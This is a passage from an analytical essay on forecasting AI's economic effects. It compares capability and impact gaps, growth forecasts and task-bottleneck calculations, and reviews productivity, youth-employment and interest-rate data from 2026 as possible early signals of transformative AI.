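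The estimate depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour, and they think only a value below about a third would prevent enormous gains. But the elasticity between capital and labour is probably higher than the elasticity between tasks, because it includes two responses to cheaper machines. Firms use more machines for old tasks, and they also give machines new tasks.

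The growth economists Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect growth to accelerate very slowly. In their model, automation makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would be without the acceleration. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical response to Jones, he uses an elasticity of 0.2 and assumes that machines take over about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, automating half of them takes about 35 years.

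Jones also points to the history of computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his remark that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed at around 2 per cent. The formula can explain this even with an elasticity of one half. If computers took over tasks making up 5 per cent of the economy, unlimited speed at those tasks would raise output by 11 per cent in total.

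The weak point in Jones and Tonetti's forecast is its assumed pace of automation. They extrapolate from a century in which each new machine took over a few tasks, but Bayesian Investor objects that more general AI could take over many at once. That would leave people with far fewer bottleneck tasks. The bottleneck argument is sound, but estimating how much bottlenecks will slow growth requires forecasting which tasks AI will still be unable to do.

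### The same gain over ten years or thirty

About 62 per cent of American workers have cognitive jobs, in management, the professions, sales and offices. If AI did all their work at unlimited speed while robots made no progress, output would rise about sevenfold once the displaced workers had moved into physical jobs such as building, caring and electrical work. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one half between cognitive and physical work.

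If this takes ten years, it adds about 21 percentage points a year to growth, enough to pass the 20 per cent threshold in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. If it takes thirty years, it adds less than 7 points a year and growth stays below the threshold, even though people end up equally rich. Slow adoption can therefore prevent a transformative effect, as measured by growth, and not just delay it.

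Ten years would be a very short time for so many people to change occupations. A sevenfold rise is also a one-time gain, so growth would return to its old rate afterwards unless AI kept speeding up invention or robots began to do the physical work.

### What economists and AI experts expect

Most growth forecasts mix a guess about capability with a guess about its effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the two separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of exceptional accuracy, and 401 members of the public.

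They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, matches them on cost and reliability, and can run robots in any home or factory. They told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 per cent chance, moderate progress 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent.

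The table gives each group's median forecast for annual growth in the United States. "AI experts" combines the company employees and the policy researchers.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
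| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for the late 2040s are the most relevant to the impact gap. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 per cent in that later period. Even the AI experts' median forecast for the 90th percentile is 9.3 per cent, less than half of Cotra's threshold. If these forecasts are right, the capability gap could end by about 2030 while the impact gap lasts past 2050 or never ends.

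The economists expect adoption to be slow. If AI progresses rapidly, they think people will use generative AI in 24 per cent of working hours in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, lists their reasons, including the long lags of earlier technologies, ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

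Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it will arrive. In economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, 94.9 per cent of the variance lies within the scenarios rather than between them. That share includes each economist's own uncertainty as well as disagreement among economists.

The small share of variance between scenarios also depends on what these economists expect from rapid progress. They give it a 14 per cent chance and expect it to add about one percentage point to growth. The difference between scenarios therefore contributes roughly 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, to a total variance of about 2.2, which is around 5 per cent. If they expected rapid progress to add ten points, the contribution would be 12, and uncertainty about capability would account for about 85 per cent of the total. Karger and colleagues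 also capped growth at 10 per cent when they pooled the forecasts, which reduces the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth.

The survey therefore shows that most economists doubt that capable AI would transform growth within twenty years, but not that the pace of AI progress matters little. It closed before most of the advances of 2026, so its respondents might now consider rapid progress more likely.

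### Will growth reach double digits?

People who build AI tend to expect much more. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), collects several examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30 per cent a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy to double during the 2030s, possibly more than once, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100 per cent a year.

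Moll and Imas think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and call 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline. They point out that even this would be massive, since growth of 4.7 per cent makes a country twice as rich in fifteen years. Growth of 16.6 per cent would make it ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. This arithmetic is a useful check on casual predictions, although growth that is hard to imagine could still happen.

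They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. Winning would not confirm their baseline, because they would also win if growth reached 12 per cent.

Moll and Imas make their case even though they say they are extremely bullish about AI and believe that an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. They also accept that a textbook growth model can produce an economic explosion. Normally each additional machine adds less than the last because there are only so many workers to operate them. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears.

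They argue that such an explosion requires five conditions to hold at once. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to scarce materials or to services they want from a human. Somebody must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to make it. AI must not cause cyberattacks that destroy a large part of the gains. It must also automate research well enough for technology to advance explosively.

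*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) supports their concern about buyers. Automation on this scale would devote a larger share of output to investment and a smaller share to consumption, so the consumer market that is supposed to reward further AI innovation could shrink.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the most detailed opposing case. They define explosive growth as world output at least 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year, and see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth by 2100. In one argument, they treat AI workers as something an economy can build. They estimate that computing power matching one human brain would cost about $15,000. If an economy invests a fifth of its output and AI matches an average American worker, growth passes 30 per cent even with no improvement in technology. But if the brain does ten times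 as much computation as they assume, explosive growth looks unlikely at the computer prices of the time.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that higher output would fund more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output further. Ideas get harder to find, but they calculate that growth would still accelerate if doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by more than about 60 per cent. They judge regulation unlikely to block explosive growth, because countries would have strong economic and military reasons to deploy AI. Besiroglu also argued in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* that growth has accelerated greatly before, and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 per cent a year while catching up. But those countries could copy technology that already existed elsewhere, which makes them a weaker precedent for growth driven by AI.

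Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with Moll and Imas less than their conclusions suggest. Even odds of explosive growth by 2100 are compatible with ordinary growth until 2040, and Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Both pairs also agree that growth could explode if AI replaced labour almost everywhere. Amodei's forecast contradicts Moll and Imas more directly because it concerns the near future.

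They differ in how they get from what AI can do to how much of the economy's work it actually does. The formula for bottlenecks can quantify this step. The table shows what share of all tasks AI would have to take over within ten years to produce various average growth rates, each of which includes 2 per cent of ordinary growth.

| Average growth | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
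| 4.5% | 11% of tasks | 18% of tasks |
| 10% | 31% of tasks | 45% of tasks |
| 15% | 45% of tasks | 62% of tasks |
| 30% | 70% of tasks | 86% of tasks |

These are minimum shares, because the calculation assumes that AI works at unlimited speed and that displaced workers find new jobs immediately. Moll and Imas's baseline requires AI to take over at least a ninth of all work in a decade, and the low end of Amodei's range requires nearly a third. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes their disagreement largely to economists' belief in weak links. The table suggests that the pace of automation matters at least as much, since even a very low elasticity does not rule out growth of 10 per cent if AI takes over nearly half of all tasks.

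Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also combines capability and adoption, in more detail. It multiplies the share of tasks AI can affect by the share of that work for which people use it. Jones is the same economist who stresses weak links, and the model uses an elasticity of 0.5.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
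| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

All three scenarios start in mid-2026, when AI does about 1.4 per cent of tasks in the model. They differ in adoption as well as capability. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it as little as in the modest one, it would do only 10 per cent of tasks, fewer than in the substantial scenario.

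Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They leave out rapid progress in robotics, and AI's contribution to research adds very little to growth in their model. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) presented that scenario's $44 trillion economy as something closer to a forecast, reporting that a model projected output could approach that figure by 2030.

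Moll and Imas have the stronger argument about national output over the next ten years. Growth of 10 per cent would require AI to take over at least half of cognitive work, or a good deal of physical work too, and millions of people to change jobs just as quickly. But their argument is no reason to expect a long capability gap, and it offers little reassurance about dangerous AI.

### Stating two separate ranges

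The capability gap and the impact gap can differ by decades, so a forecaster should give a range for each. The following procedure estimates them separately.

1. Name the events that start and end each gap. For example, Davidson's endpoints could serve for the capability gap, and the impact gap could end when growth reaches 20 per cent.
2. Estimate the capability gap from trends in AI capability, without allowing for how quickly people adopt it.
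3. Estimate the early lag, which is the time from the start of the capability gap to AI's first clear effect on national output.
4. Estimate the late lag, which is the time from the end of the capability gap to the transformative effect.
5. Calculate the impact gap, which equals the capability gap plus the late lag minus the early lag.

The late lag needs a separate estimate because stronger AI might shorten it by helping firms reorganise, design robots and plan power stations. It might also lengthen the lag by threatening more jobs and so meeting more resistance. Historical lags are a better guide to the early lag, because that lag involves tools that people still have to fit into their work.

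The numbers below are illustrative judgements, chosen to be broadly consistent with the capability trends and adoption lags so far.

| Scenario | Capability gap | Early lag | Late lag | Impact gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption everywhere | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Fast in offices, slow elsewhere | 4 years | 5 years | 15 years | 14 years |
| Slow progress and slow adoption | 12 years | 8 years | 30 years | 34 years |

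A forecaster who considered these scenarios plausible would give a range of 2 to 12 years for the capability gap and 4 to 34 years for the impact gap. Working through whole scenarios is better than combining the most extreme value of each quantity, because the early and late lags both depend on laws, managers and investment. A country that is slow to adopt early systems will probably be slow to adopt later ones too.

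The calculation can produce a negative number. If the capability gap is 2 years, the early lag 8 and the late lag 3, the transformation would arrive three years before the first clear effect of the earlier systems. In practice, the transformation itself would then be the first visible effect, and the forecaster should say that there will probably be no economic warning. Someone who thinks growth may never reach 20 per cent should state that probability separately, because it can't be expressed as a number of years.

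### Averaging and double counting

Averaging a capability gap of 3 years and an impact gap of 30 gives 16.5 years, which describes neither gap. That figure is far too long for a safety researcher, who needs the capability gap, and may be far too short for a finance minister, who needs the impact gap.

The same mistake is easy to make with growth forecasts, because they come in different units. Princeton (2026), in a summary of work by the economist Nick Bloom, contrasts Amodei's forecast, given there as 10 to 20 per cent a year, with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.5 per cent in total over a decade, or about 0.05 percentage points a year. Even with both in annual terms, averaging Acemoglu's figure with the midpoint of Amodei's range would give growth of about 7.5 per cent a year, which neither of them expects.

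Finding the input on which forecasters disagree is more useful. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Acemoglu used the same formula as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3. Their estimates differ because they made different assumptions about the tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each.

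Double counting is harder to spot. METR's recent trend in time horizons already includes whatever help AI gives to AI researchers, so shortening a forecast based on that trend by Davidson's full factor of 2.5 would count much of that help twice. Epoch AI's GATE model already includes the time needed to build equipment, so its ten-year transition needs no further allowance for construction. However, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls GATE's default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

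Survey results can cause the same error. The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 per cent already reflects the 14 per cent chance they assign to rapid progress, so lowering the forecast because rapid progress is unlikely would count that probability twice.

The five assumptions Moll and Imas list are probably not independent. AI general enough to automate the whole economy would probably automate research too, and the resulting boom would give firms more reason to invest. If each assumption had an even chance, the chance that all five held would be about 3 per cent with full independence and 50 per cent if they always held or failed together. A forecaster should therefore estimate how likely each assumption is if the previous ones already hold, and multiply those probabilities.

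## Reading economic data for signs of what is coming

Forecasters can narrow their ranges for the capability gap and the impact gap as economic data arrive. But the most familiar figure, growth in total output, is likely to be one of the last to change. Interest rates, hiring and investment could change sooner, though they also shift for many reasons unrelated to AI.

### Why total output moves late

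Suppose AI produces 1 per cent of an economy's output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. Growth in the total is an average of the two rates, weighted by share:

growth in total output = *s* × 100% + (1 − *s*) × 3%

Here *s* is AI's share of output at the start of the year.

| Year | AI's share at the start | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
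| 2 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 4% | 7% |
| 4 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 15% |
| 6 | 22% | 24% |
| 7 | 35% | 37% |

AI's own growth rate never changes, so the acceleration is entirely the effect described in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*.

Early growth figures in this scenario would not be clear evidence of AI's effect, because a tax cut or a recovery from recession could also produce growth of 4 or 5 per cent. Growth of 7 per cent in year 3 would be much harder to explain without AI, but that figure would not come out until early in year 4. Growth passes 20 per cent, the start of Cotra's range for transformative AI, in year 6, about two years after the first clear signal.

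The interval is shorter if AI grows faster. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown more than fourfold a year since 2023. If AI's output quadrupled every year from the same 1 per cent, total output would grow by 6 per cent in the first year, then by 14, 42 and 113 per cent in the next three. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because output would grow by a factor of only 1.8 in the four years before the first year in which it doubles.

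The two companies' revenue is now about 0.1 per cent of world output. If it doubled every year, it would take a little over three years to reach 1 per cent, so even the first row of the table would still be in the future. Revenue is only a rough stand-in for AI's output, though.

Spending on AI can also raise output before AI does much work. Carollo and colleagues found that investment in data centres has risen sharply, partly because companies expect demand to grow. A data centre counts as output in the year it is built, even if nobody ever uses it. Economists therefore need other figures to tell whether growth comes from building AI or from using it.

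### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) worked out what else should change if computers were about to make growth explode. He defined the singularity as the point at which growth passes 20 per cent a year. His tests for an approaching singularity use a model with two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and similar equipment). As in growth accounting, output growth is the sum of growth in labour and growth in effective capital, each weighted by its share of income.

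Effective capital is the amount of equipment multiplied by its quality. If it grows by 10 per cent a year and the workforce stays constant, output grows by 4 per cent when capital's share of income is 40 per cent, and by 9 per cent when the share is 90 per cent. Whether the share rises depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If the elasticity is below 1, labour increasingly limits output, capital's share shrinks and growth slows. If it is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 per cent, and the extra output pays for more capital, which raises growth again.

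Nordhaus ran a simulation in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was 1.25 and the quality of equipment improved by 10 per cent a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerated, even as labour's share of income shrank, so rising wages are not evidence that explosive growth is far away.

Six tests follow from this reasoning, and Nordhaus applied them to American data up to about 2015.

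| What should be happening | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, slowly |
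| Official figures are missing a surge in productivity | No sign of one outside information technology |

In Nordhaus's simulation, economic growth passes 20 per cent once capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. If that share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

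These dates come from extending a straight line, which is risky when the process is supposed to accelerate. In the example of AI doubling every year, its share of output rises by about one percentage point in the first year and by 16 in the seventh. Extending the first year's rise would give a share of less than 8 per cent after seven years, but the actual share would be 51 per cent.

### The Takeoff Tracker

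The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents the Takeoff Tracker, a set of twelve indicators that builds on Nordhaus's tests. The lab kept the tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information capital's share of all capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution and the missing productivity gains because timely estimates are hard to find. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. Companies might first raise the ratio by piling up equipment that adds little output, but a highly automated economy would lower it by getting more output from each machine.

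The additions include interest rates, electricity generation and a measure of how much of a product's price goes to the owners of capital along the whole supply chain. If a robot sells for $100, its maker pays $30 of that in wages and all the suppliers together pay another $30 in wages, capital's share is 40 per cent. If machines mined the metals, made the chips and assembled the robot without human labour, the share would be 100 per cent, and robot production could grow without being limited by the supply of workers.

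The lab grades each indicator against its behaviour before 2020:

1. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allow for the way one unusual period tends to follow another.
2. Simulate many possible paths after 2019, assuming that the underlying level stays where the trend put it in 2010.
3. Compare the average of the latest year's data with the simulated values.
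4. Call the result strong evidence of takeoff if it is at or above the 95th percentile, mild if it is between the 80th and the 95th, contradictory if it is at or below the 20th, and neutral otherwise.

For example, if electricity generation grew by less than 3 per cent in 95 per cent of the simulated paths, actual growth of 3.5 per cent would be strong evidence. The readings as of June 2026 were as follows.

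| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; the 10-year real interest rate; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any sector |
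| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. Both strong readings come from indicators that were continuing old upward trends. The simulations hold each trend flat from 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising as it did before ChatGPT will eventually get a high grade. The lab chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as evidence, but we can learn little from the result about what has changed since generative AI appeared.

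Chance also accounts for some of the high grades. Even if nothing unusual were happening, about a fifth of the twelve indicators, or two or three, would score above the 80th percentile. Five of the tracker's indicators did, but two of those measure the growing importance of software, so they are not independent of each other.

### American productivity in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in American non-farm businesses grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. On 8 December, it raised that estimate to 2.4 per cent in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It also raised its estimate of growth within the quarter from an annual rate of 3.6 per cent to 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020.

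An annual rate is how much productivity would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, so 4.9 per cent means a rise of about 1.2 per cent in three months. The first estimate of that three-month rise was about 0.9 per cent, and nearly all of the revision came from higher output. Someone who relied on a single quarter could easily miss an effect as large as the one percentage point that AI adds to growth in year 1 of the doubling example, or see one that wasn't there.

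Productivity growth over a full year is a better guide. At 2.4 per cent, it is barely above the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947, though well above the 1.5 per cent of 2007 to 2019. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and Nordhaus would expect such a fall before a growth explosion. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, adds that the surge could explain why employers created only 63,000 jobs a month while the economy grew strongly.

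Economists disagree about the cause. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks the benefits of AI are starting to appear. He estimates that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, although output had grown at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson believes that firms are moving from the investment phase of the productivity J-curve to a "harvest phase", but he cautioned that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm this. Four months later, his lab's tracker still rated labour productivity as neutral.

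Carollo and colleagues think most of the pickup predates generative AI, which counts against this reading, although they expect AI to eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, proposes a specific alternative explanation for rising productivity. In 2020 and 2021, firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to recover. If a firm has 105 workers but only enough work for 100, its output per worker rises by 5 per cent when the extra five leave, without any new technology.

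CSIS finds that productivity growth rose from about 1.3 per cent a year in 2013–19 to 2.4 per cent since 2022, mainly because labour grew more slowly. Output grew hardly any faster, whereas during the internet boom of 1995 to 2000 its growth rose from the usual 3 per cent a year to about 5 per cent. A productivity measure that adjusts for how hard firms work their staff and equipment rose by only 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026.

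The comparison between industries is more damaging to the case that AI is responsible. CSIS tried six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted where productivity had sped up or where firms had cut back on hours. Growth in hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers.

Labour hoarding is a good explanation for the years up to 2024, when the industry data end, but it becomes less convincing the longer the pickup lasts, because a firm can release a surplus worker only once. After four years of growth at 2.4 per cent instead of 1.3, output per hour is about 4 per cent higher than it would have been. For hoarding to explain each further year, firms must have had another 1 per cent of surplus labour in 2021. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose quickly while hours stayed level, as they might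 in a technology boom. But output rose by only 2.6 per cent over the full year, far less than in the late 1990s.

The best evidence that AI is raising productivity comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed found that output per worker there grew by 13.7 per cent in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7 per cent since 2010. The sector has 1.8 per cent of American jobs, but each worker produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7 per cent of output. Six extra points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. AI may be responsible for only part of the extra growth, because technology firms have also been cutting jobs after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

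Reading the figures too optimistically could be expensive. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the federal budget, began assuming that AI would raise output per worker. CSIS calculates that if the recent gains prove temporary, the government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

### Young workers in America

Employment could give an earlier signal than productivity, since a firm can stop hiring for one kind of job long before AI affects national figures. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a change in records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with.

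Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

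Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent over the same period, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 per cent.

They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat around the time of the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which include few very small firms. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the decline is not an early effect of AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups.

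AI remains a plausible cause of the gap, because the gap persists after excluding technology firms and computer occupations. The gap is also linked to how people use AI, and remote work or a general slowdown in hiring would not easily explain that link.

### What happened in Denmark

The American study measures how exposed a job is to AI, but not whether the employer uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, avoided this problem by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024. The survey covered eleven exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours.

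The researchers compared the change in users' earnings after ChatGPT's release with the change among similar people who didn't use AI. If users' earnings rose by 6 per cent and non-users' by 5, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general rise in pay.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 2 per cent. Even people who used AI every day showed no effect. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others.

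This makes it harder to blame AI for the American decline, but AI could still be a cause. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since the middle of 2025. Firms may also hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work later. A comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't would miss that effect if both groups cut junior hiring.

Regular surveys of what people do at work could detect a change well before payroll records do. In the Danish survey, 85 per cent of chatbot users had put the time they saved into other tasks. In workplaces that promoted AI, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's work. None of this appeared in average pay.

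### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

Interest rates could in principle move before AI has changed anything, since they depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that anyone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If enough people think this way, savings become scarce and real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so fear of extinction should raise real rates too.

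The standard formula is

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is expected growth in consumption. The term *ρ* reflects how much people prefer to consume now, including their chance of dying first, and *σ* reflects how strongly they want their consumption to be even over time. If *ρ* is 1 per cent and *σ* is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

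Real interest rates never went above 5 per cent in the data that Chow and colleagues examined. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake.

The 31 per cent figure applies only if everyone is certain of the boom, and a small chance of one has much less effect. Suppose investors see a 10 per cent chance that growth will stay at 2 per cent for ten years and then jump to 30 per cent for the next twenty. With the same values of *ρ* and *σ*, the 30-year real rate rises from 3 per cent to only about 3.4. Even a 50 per cent chance raises it to only a little over 5 per cent. A bond's fixed payment is worth almost nothing to someone who has become hundreds of times richer, so its price depends mainly on the futures in which growth stays ordinary. Low rates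 are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but only weak evidence that they dismiss the possibility.

### The rise in long-term rates

US long-term interest rates rose sharply in 2026. In July, the inflation-adjusted yield on 30-year government bonds, meaning the annual return from buying a bond and holding it until it matures, reached its highest level since 2008, according to *30年期美债收益率持续飙升，市场担忧美国财政赤字与通胀* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. *The bond market is flashing a 2007 warning beneath the stock market* (Mark, 2026) put the unadjusted 30-year yield at 5.444 per cent in late September, the highest since 2004.

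Higher bond yields may mean that investors are starting to expect faster growth from AI, but government borrowing is a simpler explanation. Huxiu reports that American government debt has grown from $4.5 trillion in 2007 to $31 trillion. When the government sells more bonds, it has to offer a higher yield to attract enough buyers. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) examines national saving and investment data and finds that they point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit.

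Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* instead attributes higher yields to technology companies, which are borrowing heavily to build data centres and so compete with the government for the same savings. If this is right, AI is raising interest rates, but not for the reason Chow and colleagues gave. Heavy borrowing shows that companies and their lenders expect AI to be profitable, but not that ordinary people expect to become far richer.

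Inflation and monetary policy also affect yields. Mutikani reports that in early December investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate to between 4 and 4.25 per cent. Carollo and colleagues found that demand for data-centre equipment and higher software prices had been large enough to push up overall inflation. But inflation can't explain all of the rise in yields, because inflation-adjusted yields rose too.

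The level of rates is also consistent with ordinary growth. If investors expect inflation of 2.5 per cent, a yield of 5.4 per cent leaves a real rate of about 3 per cent, which is what the formula gives for growth of 2 per cent. The rise mostly returns rates to a level that ordinary growth can explain without AI.

A more direct test is how yields respond to AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

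These declines are the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. Under a standard model, they mean that the average release made investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or think an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors expect faster growth. AI might enrich people who own shares while leaving everyone else worried about their income and more eager to hold safe bonds. It might also improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

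Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes the economist Caleb Maresca's model of the first of these possibilities. In the model, AI that automates most labour raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 per cent to over 20. If Maresca is right, falling real rates would be evidence of takeoff, but the Takeoff Tracker counts only rising ones. Until economists know whether AI raises or lowers interest rates, they can infer little about when transformative AI will arrive from the high rates of 2026 or the low ones of 2022.

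### Comparing the signals

Several signals together are harder to explain away than any one of them. If productivity and output both accelerated for several years, especially in the industries that use AI most, labour hoarding could not be the cause. If hiring of young people also fell more at firms that use AI than at similar firms that don't, the case that AI caused the decline would be much stronger. The order in the table is a judgement, since no economy has been through such a change before.

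| Signal | How early it could move | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Years ahead, if investors foresee the change, but the direction is uncertain | Budget deficits, company borrowing, central banks, demand for safe assets |
| Investment in chips, software and data centres | Before AI does much of the work that companies expect of it | Excessive optimism, higher chip prices |
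| Electricity generation | As data centres open | Weather, electric cars, new factories |
| Hiring of young people in exposed jobs | As soon as employers use AI or expect to | Changes in education, earlier overhiring, a weak economy |
| Productivity in the information sector | When software firms reorganise around AI | Job cuts after the pandemic |
| National productivity | After AI spreads well beyond software | Release of surplus workers, revisions to the data |
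| Capital's share of income | When AI replaces labour in many industries | A trend that began before generative AI, housing, measurement errors |
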